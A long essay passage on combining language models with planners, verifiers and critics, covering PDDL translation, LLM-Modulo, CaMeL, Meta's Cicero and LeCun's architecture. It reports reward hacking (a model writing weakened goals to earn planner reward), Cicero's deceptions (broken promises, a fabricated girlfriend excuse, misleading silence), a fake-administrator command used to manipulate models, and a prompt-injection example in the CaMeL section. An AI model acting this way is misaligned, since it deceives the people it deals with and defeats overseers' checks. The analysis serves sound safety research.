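| 6 | Stack red on blue | Blue is clear |

The planner checks every precondition, so if the facts in the file are true, the plan can't contain an impossible step. It is also fast. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran Fast Downward, a widely used planner, on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved all of them, in an average of 0.12 seconds each.

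The language model wrote the goal and the starting facts but chose none of the six steps. A translator still has a good deal of control over the plan, because the planner has no other source of information about what the person wanted or where the blocks are.

### Translation on robots

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, December 2025) compared this route with letting a language model plan directly. The researchers built both versions for an industrial arm. In the direct version, the language model wrote a list of subtasks, and a second language-model agent carried them out by calling ready-made tools for moving and gripping. In the PDDL version, engineers wrote a fixed description of the robot's abilities in advance, the language model translated each request into a problem file, and Fast Downward solved it. In both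 versions, a person could read and change the plan before the arm moved.

The direct version succeeded in every trial and the PDDL version in 91%, over 13 tasks and 65 trials. The PDDL version was slightly faster, taking 6.83 seconds per step compared with 7.20. If each version had 65 trials, the PDDL version failed about six times, and the difference in success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Sangchai and colleagues attribute the failures to invalid PDDL syntax, which left the planner without a usable problem to solve.

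The tasks were evidently easy enough for the language model to plan without help, so the planner's guarantee couldn't improve the results. Even in the direct version, the model could use only tools that engineers had checked beforehand. A failure caused by bad syntax is fairly harmless because the arm stays still. The study doesn't report how often a valid problem file described the wrong task.

In *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues at Tufts University compared two ways of adding a language model to a robot that already had a symbolic parser, a program that uses a hand-written grammar to turn sentences into commands. Spoken requests are often too messy for such a grammar because people hesitate or correct themselves, or because the speech recogniser mishears a word, such as "glass" as "class". The researchers first had a language model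 rewrite each request in simple English for the parser, then had it replace the parser and produce commands in the robot's format itself.

The rewriting approach did much worse than replacing the parser, although they had expected it to do at least as well, and it would have been easier to inspect. On requests using familiar actions, the best replacement parser connected words and objects correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 70.4% for rewriting. Most of the gap arose because the symbolic parser accepted only 74.2% of the rewritten requests. About 95% of the accepted requests came out right.

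The rewriting approach therefore looks better on safety than on usefulness. With it, about 4% of all requests were accepted but handled incorrectly, compared with nearly 6% with the replacement parser. These errors are the safety concern because they can send the robot to the wrong object, whereas the user only has to repeat a rejected request.

Both approaches did badly on actions missing from their training. The replacement parser named the right action in at most 22.9% of these requests, and the rewriting approach named it in none. The language models were small versions of Llama 2, from 2023, so current models would probably do far better at both jobs.

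In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (2026), Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues replaced a robot's symbolic reasoner, OntoAgent, with each of six language models in turn. In the test scenario, a ship's mechanic asks the robot to fetch a new thermostat. OntoAgent checks the plan's preconditions against its stored knowledge, detects that it has no description of the part, and requests one. The language models did not consistently check the information they had before acting, even with the same written procedures. The comparison somewhat favors OntoAgent, because the researchers built it and used its behavior as the standard for correct behavior.

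### LLM-Modulo: plans that critics can reject

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that using a language model only as a translator underuses it. They argued that a model can provide information about almost any subject but can't guarantee that it is correct, so the model should propose plans and other programs should check them.

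In their framework, the model writes a complete plan for a problem, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness. One is VAL, a standard program that steps through a plan, checks each precondition and confirms that the last step reaches the goal. Soft critics judge style, the user's preferences and similar matters, and can be language models. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the permitted rounds run out.

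If the model began the block task by picking up the red block, VAL would reject the plan because the green block is on top of it. The next prompt could include that reason, unlike a refusal from LEASH. People help build the critics' domain model and clarify the request at the start, but they don't coach the language model between rounds.

Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to mission planning at NASA, where each reviewer, human or automated, can only declare no objection to a plan. The main advantage over translation is that such critics can work on problems that PDDL can't express. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a classical planner can use far less compute when a problem does fit PDDL.

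Early results strongly supported checking GPT-4's plans. On average, about 12% of them worked across several kinds of problem. When VAL could reject bad plans for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4's success rate reached 82% on Blocks World (block-stacking problems like the one above) and 70% on Logistics (moving packages). It reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocks World, which has the same structure as Blocks World but misleading names for the actions and facts.

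These figures also show how much the loop depended on the quality of the guesses. GPT-4 solved about 35% of Blocks World problems in one attempt. If its attempts had been independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded

1 − 0.65¹⁵ ≈ 99.8%

of the time, even without any feedback. The actual 82% suggests that the model kept making related mistakes on the harder problems. VAL could reject those plans, but it couldn't supply better ones.

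Replacing VAL with the language model's own judgement removed the benefit. In tests on graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it gave only its first answer. It sometimes found a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and moved on to a wrong one.

### What reasoning models can plan alone

Results from newer models contradict the claim that language models can't plan. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocks World problems without any verifier, and 52.8% of the Mystery versions. Its success rate fell to 23.6% on larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

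o1-preview was also poor at recognising impossible requests. When the researchers added a contradictory condition to the goal, it correctly called the problem unsolvable 27% of the time and wrote a full plan 54% of the time. A verifier would reject all those plans, but repeated failures can't prove that no plan exists. A classical planner can prove it if it has time to search every possibility. Such a proof matters for questions such as whether an attacker has any route into a computer network.

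Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test, with 360 new tasks in eight domains and up to 477 blocks in the Blocks World problems. The models had no tools, and VAL checked their plans. The classical planners each had 30 minutes a task:

| System | Ordinary names, out of 360 | Random strings as names, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
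| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Replacing every name with a random string doesn't affect a classical planner, and it hardly affected Gemini. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped with those. But on the four it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names.

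Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In the planetary rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planner ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of chips.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed 115 of the 360 tasks, and its output alone doesn't reliably show which plans are valid. The researchers used VAL to help measure success, but a robot would need VAL or a similar validator to check each plan before acting.

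### Whether the outer loop still helps

For Gemini-3-flash, a smaller model, an outer loop no longer raises success on a standard set of planning problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a loop in which the language model translates the problem into PDDL, a classical planner solves it, and other language-model agents use error reports from the planner and validator to repair the PDDL. This loop differs from LLM-Modulo because the classical planner does the searching. The first three rows of the table come from LLM-Modulo tests. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) quotes the figures for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

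| Problems | Model | Alone | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | GPT-4 | about 35% | 82% |
| Mystery Blocks World | GPT-4 | at most 4% | about 10% |
| Sokoban | o1-preview | 10–12% | about 43% |
| PlanBench, four domains | GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| PlanBench, four domains | GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| PlanBench, four domains | Gemini-3-flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4's score of 27.8% looks odd, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini scored 76.6%. Settings such as how long each model could reason may explain more of this gap than planning ability does. If so, part of GPT-5.4's large gain came from its low baseline score. The PlanBench scores also depend on GPT-5-mini, which graded whether each plan matched the reference answer.

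The loop did little for GPT-5.4 on scheduling problems. Its success rate rose from 82.9% to 85.3% on finding a free slot in people's calendars and fell from 85.3% to 81.3% on planning a series of meetings. La Malfa and colleagues point out that these problems mainly require satisfying constraints rather than working out a long sequence of actions.

A verification loop can be useful even when it doesn't raise the score. If a model plans correctly 97% of the time, VAL can catch the other 3% of its plans before they are executed. Adding the loop takes little work when a verifier already exists, but for a new kind of problem, someone first has to write down the rules.

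### CaMeL: rules about where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that gives an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, final control over an AI assistant that reads emails and documents and acts through tools. CaMeL addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user.

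Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting." One language model, which sees this request but none of the user's files, writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. A second language model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and fills in the address and the name. Hidden text in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program.

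It can still change a value. If an attacker has edited the notes, the second model might return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the program would send the document there. The interpreter guards against this by recording where each value came from and who is allowed to see it. Before each tool call, it applies rules that people have written. One rule might allow a confidential document to go only to people who already have access to it. The attacker doesn't have access, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

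The first language model proposes the whole program, and the interpreter executes it and can block any step. Persuasive wording might lead a learned gate like the one LEASH uses to approve a harmful action, but it has no effect on a rule about who may read a file.

This protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an assistant without the protection. The design is also unsuited to some requests. If a user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list in an email, the first model would have to write its program without access to the list.

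The guarantee covers what the assistant does with data, but not whether the data is true. A malicious email could still make the second model write a false summary, and the interpreter would show it to the user because doing so breaks no access rule. The rules can also require approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

### A correct plan for the wrong task

A verifier checks a plan only against a formal description, so it can approve a plan that does not do what the person meant. Two small errors in the block example show how this can happen.

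In the first case, the language model leaves out the condition that blue must be on green. The planner moves green to the table, stacks red on blue and stops after four steps. VAL confirms that the plan is correct, but the person has a tower of two blocks with the third beside it.

In the second, the goal is right but the model records green as on the table. The planner therefore treats red as clear and finds another valid four-step plan: pick up blue, stack it on green, pick up red, stack it on blue. But green is still on red, so the arm adds blue to the pile and then tries to pull red out from underneath both.

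Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They gave language models planning problems in English and had them write both PDDL files, the domain and the problem. The Fast Downward planner then searched for a plan, and the researchers separately checked whether the files matched the original task. LLM+P is an earlier system that also has a language model translate the problem and a planner solve it.

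| System | Planner found a plan | Plan was for the right task | Share of solved problems that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| LLM+P with Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Model trained on planner success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

The most worrying result is in the third row, where rewarding a model whenever the planner found a plan increased the number of solved problems but reduced the number solved correctly. An engineer who watched only the planner's success rate would have missed that decline. The model could earn the reward by writing an easier problem, and weakened goals were the most common error.

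Zhang and colleagues' own method trains one model to write the files, predict whether the planner will succeed and repair the files after a failure. It was much more faithful, although its only outside feedback also came from the planner. They suggest that using one network for all three jobs limits shortcuts. Their proof relies on a simplified model of how training changes the network, so this explanation is less well supported than the measured result.

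A language model can mistranslate a problem even when people write most of the description. Monti and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on the simplest Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes one box along a straight corridor. They supplied a domain file that experts had checked, so the model only had to describe the corridor, and a planner then solved the puzzle. Over four trials on each of 80 corridors, syntax errors occurred only seven times. Most failures came from valid files that described the wrong puzzle, probably because the model had miscounted the squares. For example, if a corridor is 60 squares long and the model writes 57, the planner correctly solves the shorter puzzle, and the box stops three squares early.

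### How much better translation has become

To measure errors like these, researchers need to check whether two problem files mean the same thing. Equivalent files can have different text because they can give blocks different names or omit goal facts that the rest of the goal implies. The benchmark *Planetarium* (2024) fills in the implied facts and turns each problem into a graph of objects and relations. Two problems are equivalent if some matching of their objects makes the graphs identical.

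Translation used to be poor by this test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports results in which over 96% of PDDL translations had correct syntax but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 translate about 60 Planetarium problems from English. The planner could solve every translation, and 93% were equivalent to the reference. One worked example in the prompt raised this to 98%. GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model, reached 42% with an example.

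The problem has therefore become smaller, though results on these descriptions overstate the models' ability. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that much of their test data is fairly formal and close to the structure that PDDL needs. A person who asks a robot to "tidy up a bit" doesn't list the objects or give an exact goal.

Translations of problems involving time or numerical quantities are also harder to judge. GPT-5.5's translations passed all the automatic checks in about 97% of these cases, but at most 13% matched the reference file. A translation can differ from the reference and still be correct, because the same task can have more than one valid description. The true share of correct translations is therefore somewhere between those two figures, and nobody has measured it.

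### Checking the translation

To catch unfaithful translations, Rosa and colleagues had another language model compare the formal problem with the original request. They examined 24 of its verdicts by hand and found 13 correct, hardly better than chance. The model had rejected eight faithful translations and accepted three unfaithful ones.

That critic was GPT-4.1-mini, but a stronger model didn't solve the problem. In the GPT-5.5 test without a worked example, all 59 completed translations passed every check, including the critic, but four were not equivalent to the reference. A bad critic can also make translations worse. On one set of problems, 67% of GPT-4.1-mini's first translations matched the reference, but only 57% did after the critic and the repair loop.

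A formal check of the meaning would need a second description already known to be correct. *Planetarium* has one for each test problem, but a robot given a new request doesn't. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this problem circular. Proposals to run much more powerful AI under formal verification face the same difficulty, and their descriptions would have to cover far more than a few blocks.

As a partial check, the survey suggests making two translations of the same request and having a program search for a situation in which they disagree. If one translation requires blue to be on green and the other doesn't, the system can ask the user which is right. This check would miss a mistake that both translations share, which might happen if the same model produced both or the request was ambiguous.

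Engineers can also give the language model less to translate by having a robot's cameras and sensors supply the starting facts. The model then doesn't have to count squares or keep track of which block is on top. This would prevent the second error in the block example if the vision system is right about the blocks, but it wouldn't prevent the first, because only the person knows what tower they wanted.

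The best available check on a goal is probably to show it to that person. The goal in the block example has two conditions, while the plan has six steps. The gap can be much larger. One of GPT-5's valid plans in Corrêa and colleagues' test had 1,729 steps. Nobody could reliably review a plan that long by eye, but VAL can check it, so the person only has to read the goal. A fixed template could turn each condition back into English, such as "blue will be on green", without using a language model that might misread it. Safety Chip relied on an expert for the same kind of check.

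## Cicero: a strategic planner that decides what the language model says

Meta's Cicero puts the language model after the planner. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described the system in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in 2022. Cicero is still the clearest working example of a language model placed under a separate planner.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. In each turn, players negotiate in private, two at a time, without having to keep their promises, and then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. An attack fails if the defence has equal support, so players rarely get far without help.

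### One turn, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays Austria and negotiates with Italy:

1. A trained model reads the board and the conversation, and predicts which orders each player is likely to give. It learned to do this by imitating human games.
2. Starting from these predictions, the planner searches for strong orders. It decides to move an army from Vienna to Bohemia, with support from an Italian army.
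3. The planner sends the language model an "intent", which lists the orders it plans for Austria and the orders it wants from Italy. It picks Italy's orders by taking the ones that would help Austria most, out of those that Italy seems reasonably likely to play.
4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent, such as a proposal that Italy support the move into Bohemia so that both can grow.
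5. Filters reject bad candidates, and Cicero sends one that passes.
6. Italy asks for help taking Bulgaria in return. The planner runs again with this reply included, and Cicero's next message confirms that its army in Serbia will support the attack.

When the negotiating time runs out, Cicero plays the orders it computed last.

The search in step 2 assumes that all players want a high score but also tend to play as people usually do. For each player, it looks for a strategy π that maximises

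*u*(π) − λ × *D*(π, τ),

where *u* is the player's expected final score, τ is the imitation model's prediction, and *D* measures how far the strategy departs from that prediction. A large λ keeps the strategy close to human habits, while a small one favours the best move. Meta included the second term because an earlier program that learned only by playing against itself did badly with people. It had developed habits that human allies did not share.

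The language model therefore proposes wording but does not directly choose the moves. The filters can reject anything it writes. In games against people, a set of 16 classifiers rejected 53% of candidate messages as nonsense. A second filter checked for messages that contradicted the intent, and a third for messages that would hurt Cicero's position, for example by warning a player of an attack.

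### Teaching the language model to follow a plan

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it further on 12.9 million messages from human games. To make it follow intents, the researchers needed to label each message with the orders behind it. They could not use the orders the sender later gave, because some senders were lying. If a player promised to support an attack on Belgium and then invaded Belgium, labeling the promise with the invasion would teach the model to promise support whenever the planner's intent was to invade.

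The researchers instead trained another model to infer which orders a message would imply if it were sincere, leaving out of its training data the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). On 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred orders matched the text 97% of the time. The language model still learned from dishonest messages, but they were labelled with the orders inferred from their text.

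The planner controlled Cicero's messages fairly well. Experts judged unfiltered messages for 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but received no intents. The filter for contradictions caught about 65% of them in a test, though the test contained only 20.

### How a reply can change the plan

Other players' messages can influence the planner through the predictions in step 1. In another of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees to withdraw, the planner predicts an English retreat with 85% probability and pulls back France's fleet. If England responds with hostility, the planner predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks France to leave Kiel and Holland, the planner withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place,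 because moving them would leave France too exposed.

These predictions come from a language model separate from the one that writes the messages. False messages can easily skew its predictions when it is used on its own. In one position, it gave a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had never agreed to this, and the model gave Belgium 85%. People usually write such a message only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one. According to Brown and colleagues, the planner removes this weakness because it also accounts for whether the move would benefit England.

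The messages changed Cicero's play modestly. In games against people, the orders it computed before negotiating included about 2.1 support moves per game that matched what the other player did. Its final orders included 2.6, and human players' orders included 3.5.

### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, under an ordinary account name. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, which was enough because Cicero usually took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. It averaged 25.8% of the points in a game and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games.

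Cicero scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that an equal split would give each player, which is a strong result over 40 games. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that its score was more than double the 12.4% average of its opponents, but the points in each game add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero automatically lowers everyone else's.

The result does not show how much negotiation contributed. Meta's own simulations suggest that talking helped. A version of Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six normal copies, where an equal share is 14.3%. A version that talked without intents scored 14.5%, so the intents made no measurable difference to winning in that test. They may matter more with people, who are likely to drop an ally whose messages make no sense.

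### Strong moves, weak persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero's communication separately from its strategy. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. In each game, four copies played in silence and the other three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

The country a copy played affected its score far more than the messages it could send. Playing France added 2.8 supply centres compared with Russia, the median power. The best message condition, which allowed only messages about moves, added 0.2 compared with random messages, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 0.9, so the effect could be zero. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's simulation, because there one silent copy faced six that could coordinate against it, while here each talking copy had only two others to talk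 to.

The researchers then ran 24 games that mixed copies of Cicero with two to four people, and Cicero won 20. Because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Winning 20 by chance would still have been unlikely.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned orders before the negotiation. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient followed it and had not already planned to. They also used a program to detect messages that promised a move the sender then did not make:

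| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that changed the recipient's orders | Messages flagged as broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Cicero was also hard to persuade, which is expected because its planner follows a suggestion only if it looks good for Cicero. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, attributes Cicero's strength to knowing which moves to make. The figures for broken promises are rougher, because only about half of the messages the program flagged were broken promises.

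Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. This may partly reflect how people treat a machine, because the researchers had told them that at least one opponent was a bot.

By the end of a game, players' guesses about who was Cicero reached an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Cicero held roughly two-thirds of the opposing seats, so a player who labelled every opponent as Cicero would have scored about 0.8, if the F-score treats Cicero as the positive class. The rise from 0.58 after the first turn, and the higher scores of people who had met Cicero before, are better evidence that players learned to recognise it. In Meta's league, where nobody knew to look for a bot, one player mentioned a suspicion after a game and none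 did during play.

### Honest messages from an unreliable ally

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". This claim depends on Cicero's messages matching its intents. When Cicero writes that it will support an attack, it should be planning to do so at that moment. Honesty also made strategic sense, since a player who often lies soon runs out of allies.

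The planner was free to change its mind afterwards. It recomputed its orders after every message, and no filter compared the final orders with the promises Cicero had already sent. The conversation did have some influence on the final choice, because the planner picked the order *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*),

where τ(*a*) is how likely a person would be to give that order after the same conversation. Suppose that a person would be 50 times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. The second term then favours keeping it by 0.003 × ln 50 ≈ 0.012. Cicero would break the promise if doing so raised its expected share of the points by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The planner also ignored what a betrayal would do to the relationship in later turns, except as far as its estimate of the score happened to capture this.

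Promises about later turns had even less support from the planner. To save time, the planner chose intents only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the intents for later turns. A promise to attack Turkey next year therefore reflected what a human player might plan, and the planner had not examined it.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game transcripts for *AI Deception*, the best-known criticism of Cicero, and found cases in which it broke agreements. In the most serious one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was reassured, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the plan with Germany before the promise to England. They contrast it with a claim by Meta's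 Mike Lewis that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

The published design suggests that Cicero's behaviour was less deliberate. An intent is a fixed list of orders, so it can't express a condition such as "if anyone invades". So that Cicero could answer quickly, Meta also ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine that planned independently, and the messages to England and Germany may therefore have come from different plans. England lost its defence either way. Park and colleagues define deception by its pattern of effects and do not require an intention to deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive based on what it led people to accept, while noting that Meta had designed it for honesty. The paper adds that its own framework would not have flagged the project in advance.

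Other falsehoods had nothing to do with moves. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The check against intents could not catch this because the reply was not about an order on the board. Meta had blocked about 100 words and phrases common in invented stories about personal life, but no such list can cover every invented story.

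Cicero could also mislead people by staying silent. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it, explains how in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When the planner decided to attack an ally, the language model wrote honest messages about the attack, the filters rejected them all as bad for Cicero, and the ally heard nothing. Brown and colleagues describe the filter for harmful messages as removing only the worst three of eight candidates, so other filters probably contributed. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. People tend to write this after a silence, so the language model probably learned it from them. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not use it twice on the same player.

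In these cases, each component did roughly what Meta had designed it to do. The language model described the plan, the filter protected Cicero's position and the planner looked for points, yet together they misled the ally about what was coming. Park and colleagues go too far in calling Cicero "an expert liar", since Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it broke promises less often than people did. But the program used in that second study compares stated moves with actual ones, so it would have missed both the silence and the excuse. The most direct remedy would have been a gate that blocked any final order contradicting a promise. With such a gate, Cicero would have lost some points and been easier for opponents to exploit.

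Meta also did not tell opponents that Cicero was a bot until the study was over. Brown and colleagues defend this by saying that players might otherwise have singled it out, as some had tried to do in an earlier experiment. They accept that people could use similar technology to manipulate others, for instance to defraud them, and call for more research on safeguards before anyone uses it outside games.

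### Language models that play without a planner

General-purpose language models can now choose the moves in Diplomacy as well as write the messages. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built an open test harness that describes the board in text, lists the legal orders and lets each model keep a private diary. The models had no special training for the game. Each one played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small.

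OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2 on a scale that rewards survival, supply centres and early wins. The weakest model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 29.4. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Cicero's planner avoids invalid orders by searching only through legal ones.

The models' strategy also depended heavily on the prompt. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic instructions, and nine with instructions that strongly emphasized attacking and warned against holding still. In Cicero, a value function that Meta trained through simulated games determined the balance between attack and caution.

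A language model that controls both its messages and its moves can still break many of its promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises and judge whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, because that figure is a share of all messages, and most messages contained no promise. Some of the broken promises may have been failed attempts to keep them, because models often got support orders wrong.

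Without a planner to check whether a request makes sense, a model can also be easy to manipulate. In a separate experiment, one model sent the others a command to obey, made to look like it came from an administrator. This improved their attitude towards the sender in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. The targets were all copies of Mistral-Small, a weak model by current standards, so stronger models may resist better.

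None of these games included Cicero or a human player. The models that played are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and there seems to be no published match between Cicero and a current general-purpose model that wasn't trained for the game. Meta has released Cicero's code, so researchers could run such a match. To separate the effects of strategy and negotiation, they would need to play some games with messages and some without. They would also need to include people, because copies of Cicero barely respond to what anyone writes.

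## LeCun's and Drexler's proposals: keeping goals outside the language model

In Cicero, a planner decided what to do and a language model put it into words. Two proposals for much more capable AI separate goals from language in a similar way, mainly to keep the goals under human control. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, proposed putting a machine's goals in a module that scores predicted outcomes. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed dividing each task among many models and leaving the decisions to people. Researchers have built parts of LeCun's design, while Drexler's is mostly a way of organising models that already exist.

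### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with six modules, none of which has to be a language model. The last column shows what each might do in a robot that has to carry a knife to a chopping board:

| Module | Job | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes the chopping board the current target |
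| Perception | Estimates the state of the world | Locates the knife, the board and a child |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the effects of actions | Predicts where the blade will be after each step |
| Cost | Gives each state a number, with lower numbers for better states | Scores the distance to the board and the danger to the child |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Keeps the child's last position |
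| Actor | Proposes actions and carries out the best ones | Moves the robot |

The cost module has two parts. People write the first, the intrinsic cost, by hand, and training can't change it. For a robot, it might penalise excessive force, dangerous heat or signs of human pain. The second, the critic, is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost and can steer the agent towards a subgoal. In later talks, LeCun has used the word "guardrails" for fixed cost terms that keep a machine safe.

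The actor proposes a sequence of actions *a*[0], *a*[1] and so on. Starting from the current state *s*[0], the world model predicts each state from the one before:

*s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).

The cost of the whole plan is the sum over the predicted states,

*F* = *C*(*s*[1]) + *C*(*s*[2]) + … + *C*(*s*[*T*]),

and the cost of each state is a weighted sum of the intrinsic terms IC and the trained terms TC:

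*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ TCⱼ(*s*).

The actor searches for the plan with the lowest *F*, carries out the plan's first action or first few, and then plans again from the new state. Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in learning the world model and part of the cost from data.

### A guardrail in a two-step plan

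Suppose the robot is choosing between two plans of two steps each. The trained term is the remaining distance in metres to the chopping board, with a weight of 1. The guardrail term is 1 if the blade is within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 10.

| Plan | After step 1 | After step 2 | Total without the guardrail | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the child | 1 m left, blade near the child | 0 m left | 1 + 0 = 1 | (1 + 10) + 0 = 11 |
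| Around the table | 2 m left | 1 m left | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

With the guardrail, the robot takes the first step around the table, looks again and makes a new plan, instead of walking straight past the child.

The guardrail penalizes danger but doesn't forbid it. With a weight of 1 instead of 10, the straight plan's total penalty would be 2, and the robot would choose it. Even at 10, the robot would pass the child if every detour had a penalty above 11. The configurator sets these weights for each task. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic terms, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, but a fixed term gives little protection if another module can lower its weight. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* counts every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost as a trained network, which would include the configurator.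 A minimum weight that the configurator can't lower would fix this problem.

Fast actions can also bypass the guardrail. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a policy to imitate its own plans. The policy then acts without first using the world model or checking the cost, as Kahneman's System 1 does. The guardrail affects these actions only through the plans that the policy learned from. If none of those plans involved a child running into the kitchen, the policy may not slow down for one, and the robot would still need a separate safety check like the one in Simplex.

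### V-JEPA 2's robot arm

LeCun and colleagues at Meta built the perception and planning parts for a robot arm. In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), they trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict what hidden parts of a video contain. The network predicts a learned summary of each hidden part instead of its pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun calls this kind of network a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network to predict how an arm's movements change the scene.

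To give the arm a goal, a person supplies a picture of the result. The system tries out 800 possible movements in its world model, keeps the ones whose predicted outcomes are closest to the picture, and samples again around those. After ten rounds it carries out one movement and looks again. The researchers tested it on arms in two labs that it had not seen in training, with ten trials of each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a VLA from 2024:

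| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
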